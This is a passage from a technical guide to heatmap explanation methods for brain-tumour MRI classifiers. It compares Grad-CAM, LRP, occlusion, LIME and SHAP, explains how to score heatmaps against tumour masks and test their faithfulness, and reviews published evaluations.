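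The basic rule also breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, and the unit's relevance is still 2. The sum in the denominator is only 0.1, so the inputs receive 60 and −58. The usual remedy is to move the denominator away from zero by a small number, $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the value used for the final layer in the microscope study, the inputs receive about 5.5 and −5.3. These values are less extreme, but their total has shrunk from 2 to about 0.2. Another family of rules handles positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user decide how much the negative ones count. Giving the negative ones no weight removes the evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does. Munroe and colleagues warn that LRP is sensitive to these settings and may be difficult to tune.

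LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and gives a relevance score to each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 slice. It can therefore separate a meningioma from the skull a few millimetres away, which Grad-CAM usually can't. But a pixel with an input value of zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so LRP's basic rule gives it no relevance. If the software stores black as zero, the heatmap will show no relevance in a wide black border, even when the classifier uses that border to recognise where an image came from. At best, some relevance will appear on the scalp where the border ends.

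Šefčík and Benesova (2021), in *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification*, used BiLRP, a method related to LRP. It takes two images that a network treats as similar and draws lines between the features responsible for the similarity. Their network distinguished low-grade from high-grade gliomas reasonably well, but the lines connected areas that were not primarily related to the tumours, so they built LRP into the training loss.

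### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the probability of the chosen class falls:

$$\Delta_p=P(c\mid x)-P(c\mid x_{\setminus p})$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered. Repeating this across the slice gives a map. A positive value means that hiding the patch lowered the probability, and a negative value means that hiding it raised the probability.

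The method needs only the classifier's output, so it works on a commercial product whose internal layers the user cannot inspect. The number of runs depends on how far the patch moves each time. Covering a 224-pixel slice with separate 16-pixel patches takes 196 runs. Moving the patch 8 pixels at a time takes 729, and moving it one pixel at a time takes 43,681. Smaller steps make the map smoother, but the patch size still limits how precisely the map can locate anything.

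A patch much smaller than the tumour may leave enough of it visible for the classifier to give the same answer, which would make the tumour look unimportant. A patch much larger than the tumour also hides healthy tissue. It makes sense to try a few sizes, starting close to the size of the tumour.

The fill colour is harder to choose. Šefčík and Benesova describe the standard version with a grey window. On a contrast-enhanced brain scan, a light grey window may itself look like a tumour, while a black one may resemble fluid or the dead core of a glioblastoma. Munroe and colleagues note that partly covered images also differ from anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden tissue mattered. A black window also changes nothing at the edge of the slice, where the pixels are already black, so the border gets a value of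 zero on the map whatever the classifier has learned.

Munroe and colleagues also describe an alternative, the swap test. The software pastes a patch from the patient's scan into the same position in an image from another class, such as a healthy scan, and measures how the classifier's output changes. It then averages the results over several healthy scans. The altered image looks more like a brain than one with a grey square does. But if the dataset's healthy scans come from another source, the patch keeps the sharpness and brightness of the patient's scan, and the classifier might react to those.

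Occlusion can also miss clues that substitute for each other. Take a hypothetical meningioma slice on which the classifier can use either the tumour or the strip of skull beside it:

| Regions left visible | Probability of meningioma |
|---|---|
| Tumour and skull | 95% |
| Tumour only | 90% |
| Skull only | 85% |
| Neither | 25% |

Hiding the tumour lowers the classifier's score by 10 percentage points, hiding the skull lowers it by 5, and hiding both lowers it by 70. An occlusion map, which hides one region at a time, would show only two faint spots. When the tumour is covered, the classifier still gets the right answer from the skull, which is the kind of reliance the developer is trying to detect.

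Probabilities close to 100% cause a similar problem. In a two-class network, if the chosen class's score is 10 higher than the other's, its probability is 99.995%. If hiding a patch cuts the difference to 6, the probability is still 99.75%. Recording the score before softmax makes the change visible.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many regions at once and works out what each contributed. It first divides the slice into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness. It then makes a large number of copies of the slice, often about 1,000, with a random selection of superpixels hidden in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally, it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible:

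$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_s \pi_s\left(f(x_s)-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i b_{si}\right)^2$$

In copy $s$, $b_{si}$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The classifier's output for that copy is $f(x_s)$, and the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the relevance of superpixel $i$. The weight $\pi_s$ is larger for copies that more closely resemble the original. LIME usually also limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so a region missing from the map may still have affected the output.

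The fit can give very different coefficients for the same classifier, depending on how the rows are weighted. If all four rows of the meningioma table count equally, the fit gives the tumour 37.5 points and the skull 32.5. If the row with both regions hidden counts for almost nothing, because it is least like the original slice, the coefficients fall to about 10 and 5, the same as with occlusion.

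The heatmap's resolution depends on the superpixels. A bright tumour surrounded by darker brain will probably get one or more of its own. A meningioma that touches equally bright dura may end up in the same superpixel as the dura, and making more copies will not separate them. So besides choosing the fill colour and the number of copies, the user has to check the superpixels before reading the map. LIME hides superpixels at random, so running it again with a different random seed shows whether their ranking is stable.

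### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are pixels or regions, and the payoff is the classifier's output. The relevance of region $i$ is the average change in output when that region becomes visible, taken over every order in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

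$N$ is the set of all $n$ regions, $S$ is a group of regions that are already visible, and $v(S)$ is the output when only that group is visible.

The meningioma table allows only two orders. The tumour raises the probability by 65 points, from 25% to 90%, if it appears before the skull, but by only 10 if it appears after, which averages 37.5. The skull adds 60 points if it appears first and 5 if it appears second, which averages 32.5. Together these averages make 70 points, the difference between the full slice and the slice with both regions hidden. SHAP values always add up to this whole difference, so two clues that can replace each other share the credit instead of both appearing unimportant.

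An image split into 50 superpixels has $2^{50}$ combinations, over a thousand trillion, which is too many to test. A map of individual pixels would involve far more. Practical versions either sample some of the combinations or use the network's gradients as a shortcut. The user chooses the version, the regions, and the number of samples.

Users also have to choose whether to replace hidden pixels with black, a blurred copy of the slice, or the corresponding pixels from other scans. This choice slightly affects what the heatmap measures. If the replacement pixels come from healthy scans, for example, the heatmap measures what makes this slice different from those scans, including any difference in how the hospitals processed them.

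*Utilizing customized CNN for brain tumor prediction with explainable AI* shows that red areas on a brain scan's heatmap count towards a tumour prediction and blue areas count against it. Normal brain tissue can correctly be blue, since its healthy appearance is evidence against a tumour.

### Heatmaps during development

Heatmaps are most useful when there is still time to change the training data. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers had to count the images to find out why: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They replaced some of the images to include more female doctors and male nurses, and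 the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

Windisch, Weber and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to brain MRI in *Implementation of model explainability for a basic brain tumor detection*. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort slices into glioblastoma, vestibular schwannoma (a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance) and no tumour. They added Grad-CAM early in development instead of waiting until accuracy was high, and report that making the network more explainable helped them identify potential bias and choose appropriate training data.

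A bias could have arisen from the researchers' data sources. They used scans from a public glioblastoma collection and from the healthy volunteers of IXI, so a network could tell at least some of the healthy slices from the glioblastomas by which dataset they came from. The researchers may not have found the problem through the heatmaps alone, because they also used a Bayesian version of the network, which estimates how uncertain each answer is.

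A later study from the same group covered only vestibular schwannomas. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classifying Laterality of Vestibular Schwannomas*, Sager, Näf and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 to classify the tumour as being on the left or the right. They used 2,538 contrast-enhanced slices from 539 patients in Munich. The network was 97.4% accurate on other Munich patients and 92.8% accurate on 74 patients from a Swiss hospital.

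They then made Grad-CAM maps for ten of the Swiss slices. In the five that the network classified correctly, the maps highlighted the tumour along with a larger part of the cerebellum and the cerebellopontine angle, the space beside the brainstem where these tumours grow. In three of the five it got wrong, the maps highlighted areas containing blood vessels, which also brighten with contrast. In the other two, the highlighting spread over larger areas of the image.

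The heatmap method may partly explain the wide focus. ResNet-34's last convolutional layer reduces a 224-pixel slice to 7 by 7 maps. If the researchers used that layer, as is usual, the heatmap would have extended past the edges of a small tumour even if the network had used only the tumour. Sager and colleagues show ten examples and acknowledge that they did not assess the heatmaps quantitatively, so it is unclear whether the other slices show the same pattern.

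After making the maps, the researchers tested the network on slices taken without contrast agent, reasoning that it might still work on them if it used more than the bright tumour. On 73 such slices from the Swiss hospital, it was 79.5% accurate (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 88.8%). Guessing the side would give about 50%. The drop from 92.8% suggests that the network depended heavily on contrast, but its above-chance accuracy shows that it had also learned something else.

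Koechli, Vu and colleagues (2022) give a clue to what that was in *Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Vestibular Schwannomas on Single MRI Slices*. They cut the same slices down the middle and trained a network to predict whether each half contained a tumour. With contrast, it was 91.2% accurate on the Swiss patients, close to the earlier result. Without contrast, accuracy fell to 51.4%, about the same as guessing.

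Koechli and colleagues suspect that the earlier network had compared the two sides of the head, which is impossible with only one half. That would mean it used healthy tissue much as a radiologist does, as a reference for how the other side should look. The evidence is indirect because the tasks also differ. A network that identifies the tumour's side only has to find one side slightly more tumour-like than the other, whereas a network that judges a single half needs a fixed cut-off, and a cut-off learned from bright tumours could fail on dull ones. The Grad-CAM maps show where the network responded, but not whether it was comparing one place with another.

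### Choosing a method

| Method | What a high value means | Finest detail on a 224-pixel slice | Runs per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Filters that favour the class responded here | 32-pixel cell in a ResNet | 1, plus part of a backward pass |
| LRP | The pixel received a large share of the score | 1 pixel | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Occlusion | Hiding this patch alone lowered the probability | The patch | 196 with separate 16-pixel patches, plus 1 for the original |
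| LIME | Visibility of this region raised the output in a fitted linear model | A superpixel | About 1,000 |
| SHAP | Revealing this region raised the output on average | A region or pixel | $2^n$ for $n$ regions, fewer with sampling |

Grad-CAM suits a first look at a new classifier because it can cover a whole test set in minutes. It exposes gross faults well, such as a focus on the neck or on a label in the corner of the image. The developer should include maps for the "no tumour" class and maps made with reversed gradients. The developer should also examine a random sample of correct answers along with the errors, because a shortcut usually produces correct answers on the developer's own data and the errors alone may not reveal it.

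LRP suits finer questions, such as whether the evidence lies in a meningioma or in the bone next to it. Occlusion tests more directly whether the classifier needs a region, provided that the result holds with at least two fill colours. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are the options when the classifier's internal layers are inaccessible.

If several regions might substitute for each other, SHAP is the best of the five methods. With a tumour mask, a developer can divide the slice into five regions: the tumour, a rim around it, the rest of the brain, the skull and scalp, and the background. These have only 32 combinations, so the SHAP values can be calculated exactly with little computation. The result is five numbers per slice instead of a detailed picture, but they measure how much the classifier relied on each region, and the developer can average them over each class. The background needs a fill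 other than black because it is already black.

It is sensible to run more than one method, as Iftikhar and colleagues did when they applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME to the same network. Disagreement between methods does not necessarily mean that one has failed. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of only 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the regions identically. All the existing methods they tested had lower correlations with occlusion. Some of the difference is expected because Grad-CAM and occlusion measure different things.

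None of the five helps much with a clue that is spread across the whole slice. If the healthy scans are blurrier than the tumour scans, the difference in sharpness is present inside the tumour too, so a map could put all its relevance there even though the classifier was responding to sharpness. A better test is to blur every test image by the same amount and check whether the classifier's answers change.

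## Scoring the heatmap against the tumour and testing whether to believe it

A test set of 1,000 slices produces 1,000 heatmaps, too many to judge by eye. If the slices come with tumour masks, software can measure how well each heatmap agrees with its mask and average the results. The average shows how much of the highlighting lies on tumours, but researchers need separate tests to check whether the heatmaps correctly show which parts of the image the classifier relies on.

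### Three scores

The tumour share is the fraction of a heatmap's positive relevance in the brain that falls inside the tumour mask:

$$s=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}R_i^+}{\sum_{i\in B}R_i^+}$$

Here $R_i^+$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ with negative values set to zero, $T$ is the set of pixels in the mask, and $B$ is the set of pixels in the brain, including the tumour. Papers also call this measure, or a version computed over the whole image, relevance mass accuracy, energy in the mask or feature portion. Šefčík and Benesova used tumour shares to judge their retrained glioma classifier.

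The tumour share needs no cut-off, but it ignores evidence against the class and relevance outside the brain. A heatmap with 90% of its relevance on the image border and 10% on the tumour would get a perfect share of 1. The fraction of relevance outside the brain therefore needs reporting too.

Overlap compares two regions, and its usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). As *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for heatmaps, sets out, the software first selects the pixels whose relevance exceeds a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels that are in both the selected region $H$ and the mask $T$ by the number that are in at least one of them:

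$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap T|}{|H\cup T|}$$

If the mask covers 400 pixels and the heatmap selects 1,000, 300 of them inside the mask, the IoU is 300/1,100, or 0.27. A different threshold would select a different region and could give a very different score.

A heatmap can be in the right place and still have a low IoU. A classifier might use only the bright rim of a glioblastoma, in which case an accurate heatmap would leave out most of the mask. Coarse heatmaps also score low on small tumours. A pituitary tumour 1 cm across fills about 6% of a Grad-CAM cell in a ResNet, so a heatmap that highlights only the right cell can't score above about 0.06.

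The pointing test checks whether the hottest pixel falls inside the mask, and the score is the percentage of images that pass. It is easy to understand and needs no threshold, but it ignores the rest of the heatmap. A heatmap can pass with most of its relevance on the skull, or fail because its hottest pixel is just outside a tumour that it otherwise covers well.

All three scores count everything outside the mask as a miss, including a meningioma's dural tail and brain tissue that a glioma has invaded. None of them works on "no tumour" slices, which have no mask.

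### The area baseline

Suppose a tumour fills 5% of the brain and the tumour share is 0.22. That means 78% of the relevance lies outside the tumour, which sounds bad. But the tumour is small, so its relevance per pixel is much higher than that of the rest of the brain:

$$\frac{0.22/0.05}{0.78/0.95}=\frac{4.4}{0.82}\approx 5.4$$

If a tumour fills 5% of the brain and receives 22% of the heatmap's relevance, the average tumour pixel has 5.4 times the relevance of the average pixel elsewhere in the brain. If the tumour filled 22% of the brain, the same share of relevance would be no better than that of a heatmap spread evenly over the brain. The tumour's share of relevance is therefore hard to interpret without its share of the area. The pointing test has the same baseline, since a randomly chosen pixel lands in a tumour that fills 5% of the brain 5% of the time.

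The tumour's share of the relevance and its share of the area have to be measured over the same region. Some studies use the whole image for both, so a heatmap can score above the baseline just by distinguishing the brain from the background. If the brain fills 40% of the image, a heatmap spread evenly over the brain and nowhere else will give the tumour a share of the relevance 2.5 times its share of the area.

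A stricter baseline is to score each heatmap against masks from other patients with the same type of tumour. Pituitary tumours all grow in much the same place, so a heatmap that always highlights the sella will do well against the area baseline without responding to the individual patient's tumour. The stricter baseline reveals this because the heatmap will score about as well against other patients' masks as against the patient's own.

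### How well Grad-CAM located gliomas

Esmaeili, Vettukattil and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps from three CNNs in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Machine Interaction in Brain Tumor Localization* (2021). They used scans from 354 people with gliomas, combining T2-weighted images with FLAIR, a similar sequence in which the fluid around the brain is dark. The networks learned to separate 19,200 slices that contained tumour from 14,800 that did not. Because all the slices came from these patients, the networks could not separate the classes by recognising scans of healthy volunteers from another source. They could still have used the slice's height in the head, because the tumour-free slices probably came more often from the top and bottom of the brain.

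The researchers scaled each heatmap from 0 to 1 and selected the pixels at 0.5 or above. They counted a "hit" when these pixels covered more than half of the tumour mask.

| Network | Hits | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.1% | 79.1% | 92.1% |
| MobileNet | 77.8% | 76.7% | 88.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 73.8% | 87.3% |

Classification performance correlated with localisation performance (0.46), but Esmaeili and colleagues concluded that the networks had classified a considerable number of tumour slices using features other than the tumour. Based on the table, if DenseNet-121 was as accurate on tumour slices as it was overall, it classified at least about 11% of them correctly while its heatmap missed half or more of the tumour.

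The high localisation scores warrant caution. A heatmap that selected the entire brain would count as a hit every time, and the study gives no area baseline. The IoU values are also surprisingly high. A miss can't have an IoU above 50%, so if the DenseNet-121 figure is an average over all tumour slices, its hits must have averaged at least 86%. DenseNet-121's last feature maps have only 8 by 8 cells for a slice of this size, and a blob enlarged from so few cells would rarely fit a tumour that closely.

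*Evaluation of Automated Brain Tumor Localization by Explainable Deep Learning Methods* (Esmaeili, Antun and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference abstract from the same group, used 184 patients and the same definition of a hit. It put DenseNet-121's localisation at 64%, compared with 81.1% in the later paper. Both report a correlation of 0.46 with a p-value of 0.005, a match that would be unlikely given the different data.

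### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

Plausibility is how well a heatmap agrees with what a radiologist would point to, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier used. Tumour share, IoU and the pointing test all measure plausibility. As Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) explain in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, an expert's annotation can't measure faithfulness, because the expert doesn't know how the classifier reached its answer.

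| | Classifier used the tumour | Classifier used something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap on the tumour** | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
| **Heatmap elsewhere** | Implausible and unfaithful | Implausible but faithful |

If the heatmap is plausible and faithful, the classifier is working as intended and the heatmap shows it. An implausible but faithful heatmap reveals a fault in the classifier, which helps its developer look for the shortcut and change the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that such a heatmap may be clinically uninformative, which is true for a doctor who wants to know about the tumour. An implausible and unfaithful heatmap raises a false alarm, and the developer may waste weeks repairing a classifier that works.

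The dangerous case is when a heatmap highlights the tumour but the classifier did not use it. This can easily happen because a tumour is often the brightest object in a contrast-enhanced slice and has sharp edges, so a method that tends to highlight bright pixels or edges will highlight it whatever the classifier has learned. The classifier might be using the skull or the blurriness of the scan, and the heatmap would still look reassuring. Doctors may be especially prone to this error. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the explanation was completely faithful, and so accepted or rejected the classifier's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked.

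A tumour share cannot separate the two cases in the top row of the table. One way to separate them is to hide the highlighted pixels and check whether the classifier's output changes. Another is to build images for which the correct heatmap is known. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) adds three to five artificial lesions to a real brain slice at random positions. The lesions in a slice are either all compact or all irregular, and a CNN has to classify the slice as one or the other. Only the lesions predict the class, so if the CNN is accurate, relevance elsewhere is an error in the heatmap. But a method that only highlights bright objects could do well on this test, because the lesions are bright.

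### Testing 16 methods on glioma scans

Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and several forms of SHAP, on a 3D CNN that classified gliomas from the BraTS 2020 dataset as lower-grade or high-grade. The CNN was 87.8% accurate and used four MRI sequences for each patient: T1, T1 with contrast, T2 and FLAIR.

Radiologists don't give equal weight to all four. One neurosurgeon in the study estimated spending 90% of the reading time on the contrast-enhanced images. The researchers therefore devised a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), which is an average of the tumour shares in the separate sequences, weighted by each sequence's importance:

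$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m\varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m\varphi_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the heatmap for sequence $m$ that falls inside the tumour mask. The weight $\varphi_m$ is a Shapley value, the same kind of average that SHAP uses. The researchers calculated it by blacking out the tumour in different combinations of sequences and measuring how the classifier's accuracy changed. They then rescaled the weights to between 0 and 1.

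For example, suppose the tumour shares are 0.5 in the contrast-enhanced images, 0.2 in FLAIR, and 0.1 in both T1 and T2, and the weights are 0.5 for contrast, 0.4 for FLAIR, 0.1 for T1 and 0 for T2. The MSFI is 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.34. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour only in T2 would score zero, because the classifier did not depend on the tumour there.

The researchers also made a synthetic dataset in which a round tumour stood for low grade and an irregular one for high grade. The shape matched the label in all of the contrast-enhanced images and 70% of the FLAIR images. They then tested the trained classifier on cases where only one of the two sequences had the right shape. It was 99% accurate when only the contrast-enhanced image was right and 0% accurate when only the FLAIR image was, so it relied entirely on the contrast-enhanced images. Because the researchers knew which sequence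 the classifier used, MSFI on this dataset measures how faithfully a heatmap reflects the classifier's reasoning.

| Method | Tumour share, real scans | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift (a relative of LRP) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
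| LIME | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

No method reached 0.5 on the synthetic scans, and scores varied widely from patient to patient. The ranking of the methods also depended on the score used. When the researchers removed the highlighted features of the real scans in order of importance, LIME produced the fastest drop in accuracy relative to random removal, although it had one of the lowest tumour shares. The scores have no area baseline, so it is hard to tell how far Grad-CAM's 0.02 is from chance.

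Jin and colleagues also checked whether a doctor could use a poor heatmap as a warning of a wrong answer. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI differed significantly between correct and incorrect classifications. But the two groups overlapped so much that a low score on one patient would be little help in judging whether the classifier was wrong.

Doctors' ratings of the heatmaps were also inconclusive. Six neurosurgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgement, and they barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average rating correlated with tumour share at 0.43 and with IoU at 0.26. The panel was small, but the result suggests that one radiologist's approval of a set of heatmaps is weak evidence even that they are plausible.

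### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that takes little computation and catches some unfaithful heatmap methods. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. The random network has learned nothing about the images, so if its heatmap looks the same as the original, the original can't be showing what the trained network learned.

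They randomised the networks one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map's ranking of the pixels with the original's. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, even when the whole network was random. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

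Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and integrated gradients does something similar along a path from a blank image to the real one. On a photograph of a bird, both methods still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had become random. The positive and negative values had been scrambled, so the rank correlation fell to about zero, but a person looking at the maps could easily have missed this. The outline remained because multiplying by the image puts the image's structure into the heatmap. On a contrast-enhanced brain scan that structure includes the bright tumour, so these methods can produce the dangerous combination. The same can happen with LRP, since a common version of it is equivalent to gradient-times-input in some networks.

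In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned nothing general about the classes, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

These tests can't show that a method is faithful, because a map may depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. A failure isn't entirely conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

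This may help explain why guided backpropagation did best on Jin's synthetic scans. The tumour in those scans was probably both the feature the classifier used and the most conspicuous object, so the method could have done well either by highlighting that feature or by tracing the object's edges. A scan in which the classifier relies on something inconspicuous would be a harder test.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

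Newer classifiers have not made the heatmaps much better at finding the tumour. The two most useful evaluations used expert masks from the Figshare dataset. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 on patients who were not in its training data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) compared two CNNs and four vision transformers, all trained on a recent release of the merged Kaggle set. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information across them.

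The table gives Grad-CAM results, with an extra column for occlusion. "Relevance in tumour" is a share of the whole image's relevance, not just the brain's.

| Network | Accuracy | Pointing test | Relevance in tumour | Times area baseline | Occlusion, times area baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Akter and colleagues) | 93.6% | 27.2% | 11.2% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny (Asare) | 95.0% | 25.5% | 9.5% | 5.8 | 1.8 |
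| EfficientNetV2-M (Asare) | 95.6% | 13.9% | 8.5% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| ViT-L/16 (Asare) | 95.3% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Swin-V2-S (Asare) | 94.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| MedSigLIP-448 (Asare) | 95.4% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2-L (Asare) | 94.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Asare's six networks are almost equally accurate, but their heatmaps differ greatly. DINOv2-L's Grad-CAM heatmaps put less relevance on the tumour than an even spread would, yet it scores best of the six when the heatmaps are made by occlusion. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny drops from first under Grad-CAM to fifth under occlusion. The occlusion scores come from only 40 slices, but a reversal this large means a low Grad-CAM score is poor evidence that a network does not use the tumour.

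Part of the problem seems to be how Grad-CAM behaves on transformers. For ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448, 33% to 42% of the relevance was in the outer 10% of the image. On the same 40 slices, ViT-L/16 had 51.7% of its relevance in the brain and 6.1% in the tumour, so the tumour's share of the brain relevance was about 12%. EfficientNetV2-M had a similar share, about 11%, but nearly all of its relevance was in the brain, so the tumour share alone would not distinguish the two networks.

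Asare concludes that the maps located tumours poorly. The IoU scores, which never exceeded 0.076, make the maps look worse than they were. Asare calculated the scores from the top 20% of each heatmap, but the average tumour filled only 1.6% of the image. Even a selection that always contained the whole tumour would therefore average only about 0.08. EfficientNetV2-M's 0.076 means its selected regions contained more than 90% of the tumour area. The maps were still imprecise, because a fifth of the image is a large part of the brain. Only 6 of the 165 slices with masks came from Asare's clean test subset, so the scores may not apply to new patients.

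Scores can also differ greatly between classes. Akter and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 94.9% of pituitary slices correctly, but only 7.1% passed the pointing test and 3.2% of the relevance was in the tumour. Pituitary tumours are small and the study gives no area baseline, so 3.2% may well be above chance. The classifier may also have used the tumour's surroundings, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

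Akter and colleagues then trained a second version of the network with a penalty that encouraged its heatmaps to move with the image when the software flipped or cropped a slice. The share of relevance in the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the pointing score rose from 27.2% to 36.0%. This made the heatmaps more plausible, but three tests gave no clear evidence that they were more faithful. The correct class's probability rose faster than before when the hottest pixels were revealed first, which is an improvement, but it also fell more slowly when they were hidden first, which is a deterioration. The third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both versions.

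*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap within one classifier, a three-dimensional ResNet-34 that separated gliomas from meningiomas with 96% accuracy. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps from its first three stages passed the pointing test in 21.9%, 6.4% and 13.1% of patients, while a new kind of map passed in 80.2%. The pass rate expected by chance was about 1.8%.

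The researchers trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the scan from the classifier's internal features. They computed the new map from the gradients of the reconstruction's average brightness rather than from the class score. Blanking out the classifier's deepest features lowered the pointing score only to 71.7%, but blanking out the link from the earliest stage lowered it to 8.6%. The map therefore seems to find tumours mainly from fine image detail rather than from the information the classifier used to tell glioma from meningioma.

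Pagonis and colleagues argue that the features still carry class information because they come from the trained classifier, and hiding the highlighted voxels (three-dimensional pixels) lowered the classifier's confidence. But if the classifier used the tumour, hiding the voxels inside a hand-drawn tumour outline would lower its confidence too. The Grad-CAM map with the worst pointing score, 6.4%, had the highest average faithfulness score of the four maps, although the difference from the new map was not statistically significant.

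Some recent papers report much higher agreement, but their numbers measure other things or come from selected cases. *An Explainability-Aware Transformer Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation and Classification Using MRI* (Jabbar, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Grad-CAM IoU" of 0.692, which it describes as a measure of how stable the heatmap is when the image changes slightly. A stable heatmap can still highlight the wrong place. *A multi-level attention CNN-transformer based framework for the detection of brain tumor* (Kaprekar, Gudigar and colleagues, 2026) defines the "tumour region" as the hottest part of the heatmap itself, so its region scores can't show whether the heatmap misses the tumour. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) reports an IoU of about 0.78 for meningiomas, but for selected cases.

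### A procedure for scoring and checking heatmaps

1. Make heatmaps for every test image, including those that the classifier gets wrong, and report the scores separately for each class. Pagonis and colleagues first calculated their faithfulness scores on 420 patients whom the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently. The other 30, half of them confident errors, had lower scores. For an error, map the predicted class as well as the true one, since the predicted class's map is the one that might explain the mistake.

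2. Use at least two methods that work differently, such as LRP and occlusion. If they disagree about a network, as Grad-CAM and occlusion did about DINOv2-L, report both.

3. Give the tumour share together with the tumour's share of the brain's area and the fraction of relevance outside the brain. For pituitary tumours, also score the heatmaps against other patients' masks.

4. Randomise the network's weights, make the heatmaps again and calculate the same scores, using several random seeds. If the tumour fills 5% of the brain and the trained network's share is 0.22, a random network's share of 0.06 would suggest that training accounts for most of the difference from the baseline. A share of 0.19 would suggest that the method is mostly highlighting bright tissue.

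5. If the tumour share is well above all these baselines, hide the tumour and run the classifier again. In the earlier meningioma example, the classifier responded to the tumour but could still give the right answer from the skull alone, and a high tumour share would not reveal that.

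## Hiding the tumour or the healthy tissue and testing again

A removal test hides or alters part of an image and measures how the classifier's accuracy or answer changes. It gives stronger evidence than a heatmap because it is an experiment on the classifier, whereas a heatmap is an estimate that varies with the method used to produce it. Suppose a developer covers the tumour in 500 slices and the classifier still identifies the right tumour type in 450 of them. The classifier did not need the covered pixels to get those 450 right, even if every heatmap was brightest there.

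To make an occlusion heatmap, the developer hides one small patch of the scan at a time and tests the classifier again. In a full removal test, the developer uses the tumour masks to hide each tumour completely and then runs the classifier on the whole test set.

### Four ways to alter the image

The most direct design hides the tumour. A classifier with a "no tumour" class should then switch to it. One trained on Figshare can only answer with a tumour type, so its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. That level is 46.5%, because always answering "glioma" would be right on 1,426 of the 3,064 slices. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven class sizes, so giving the same answer every time scores 33.3%.

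The reverse design keeps only the tumour and blacks out everything else. It makes sense to run both, because either one alone can mislead.

| What the classifier needs | Accuracy with the tumour hidden | Accuracy with only the tumour visible |
|---|---|---|
| The tumour | Falls | Stays high |
| The surroundings | Stays high | Falls |
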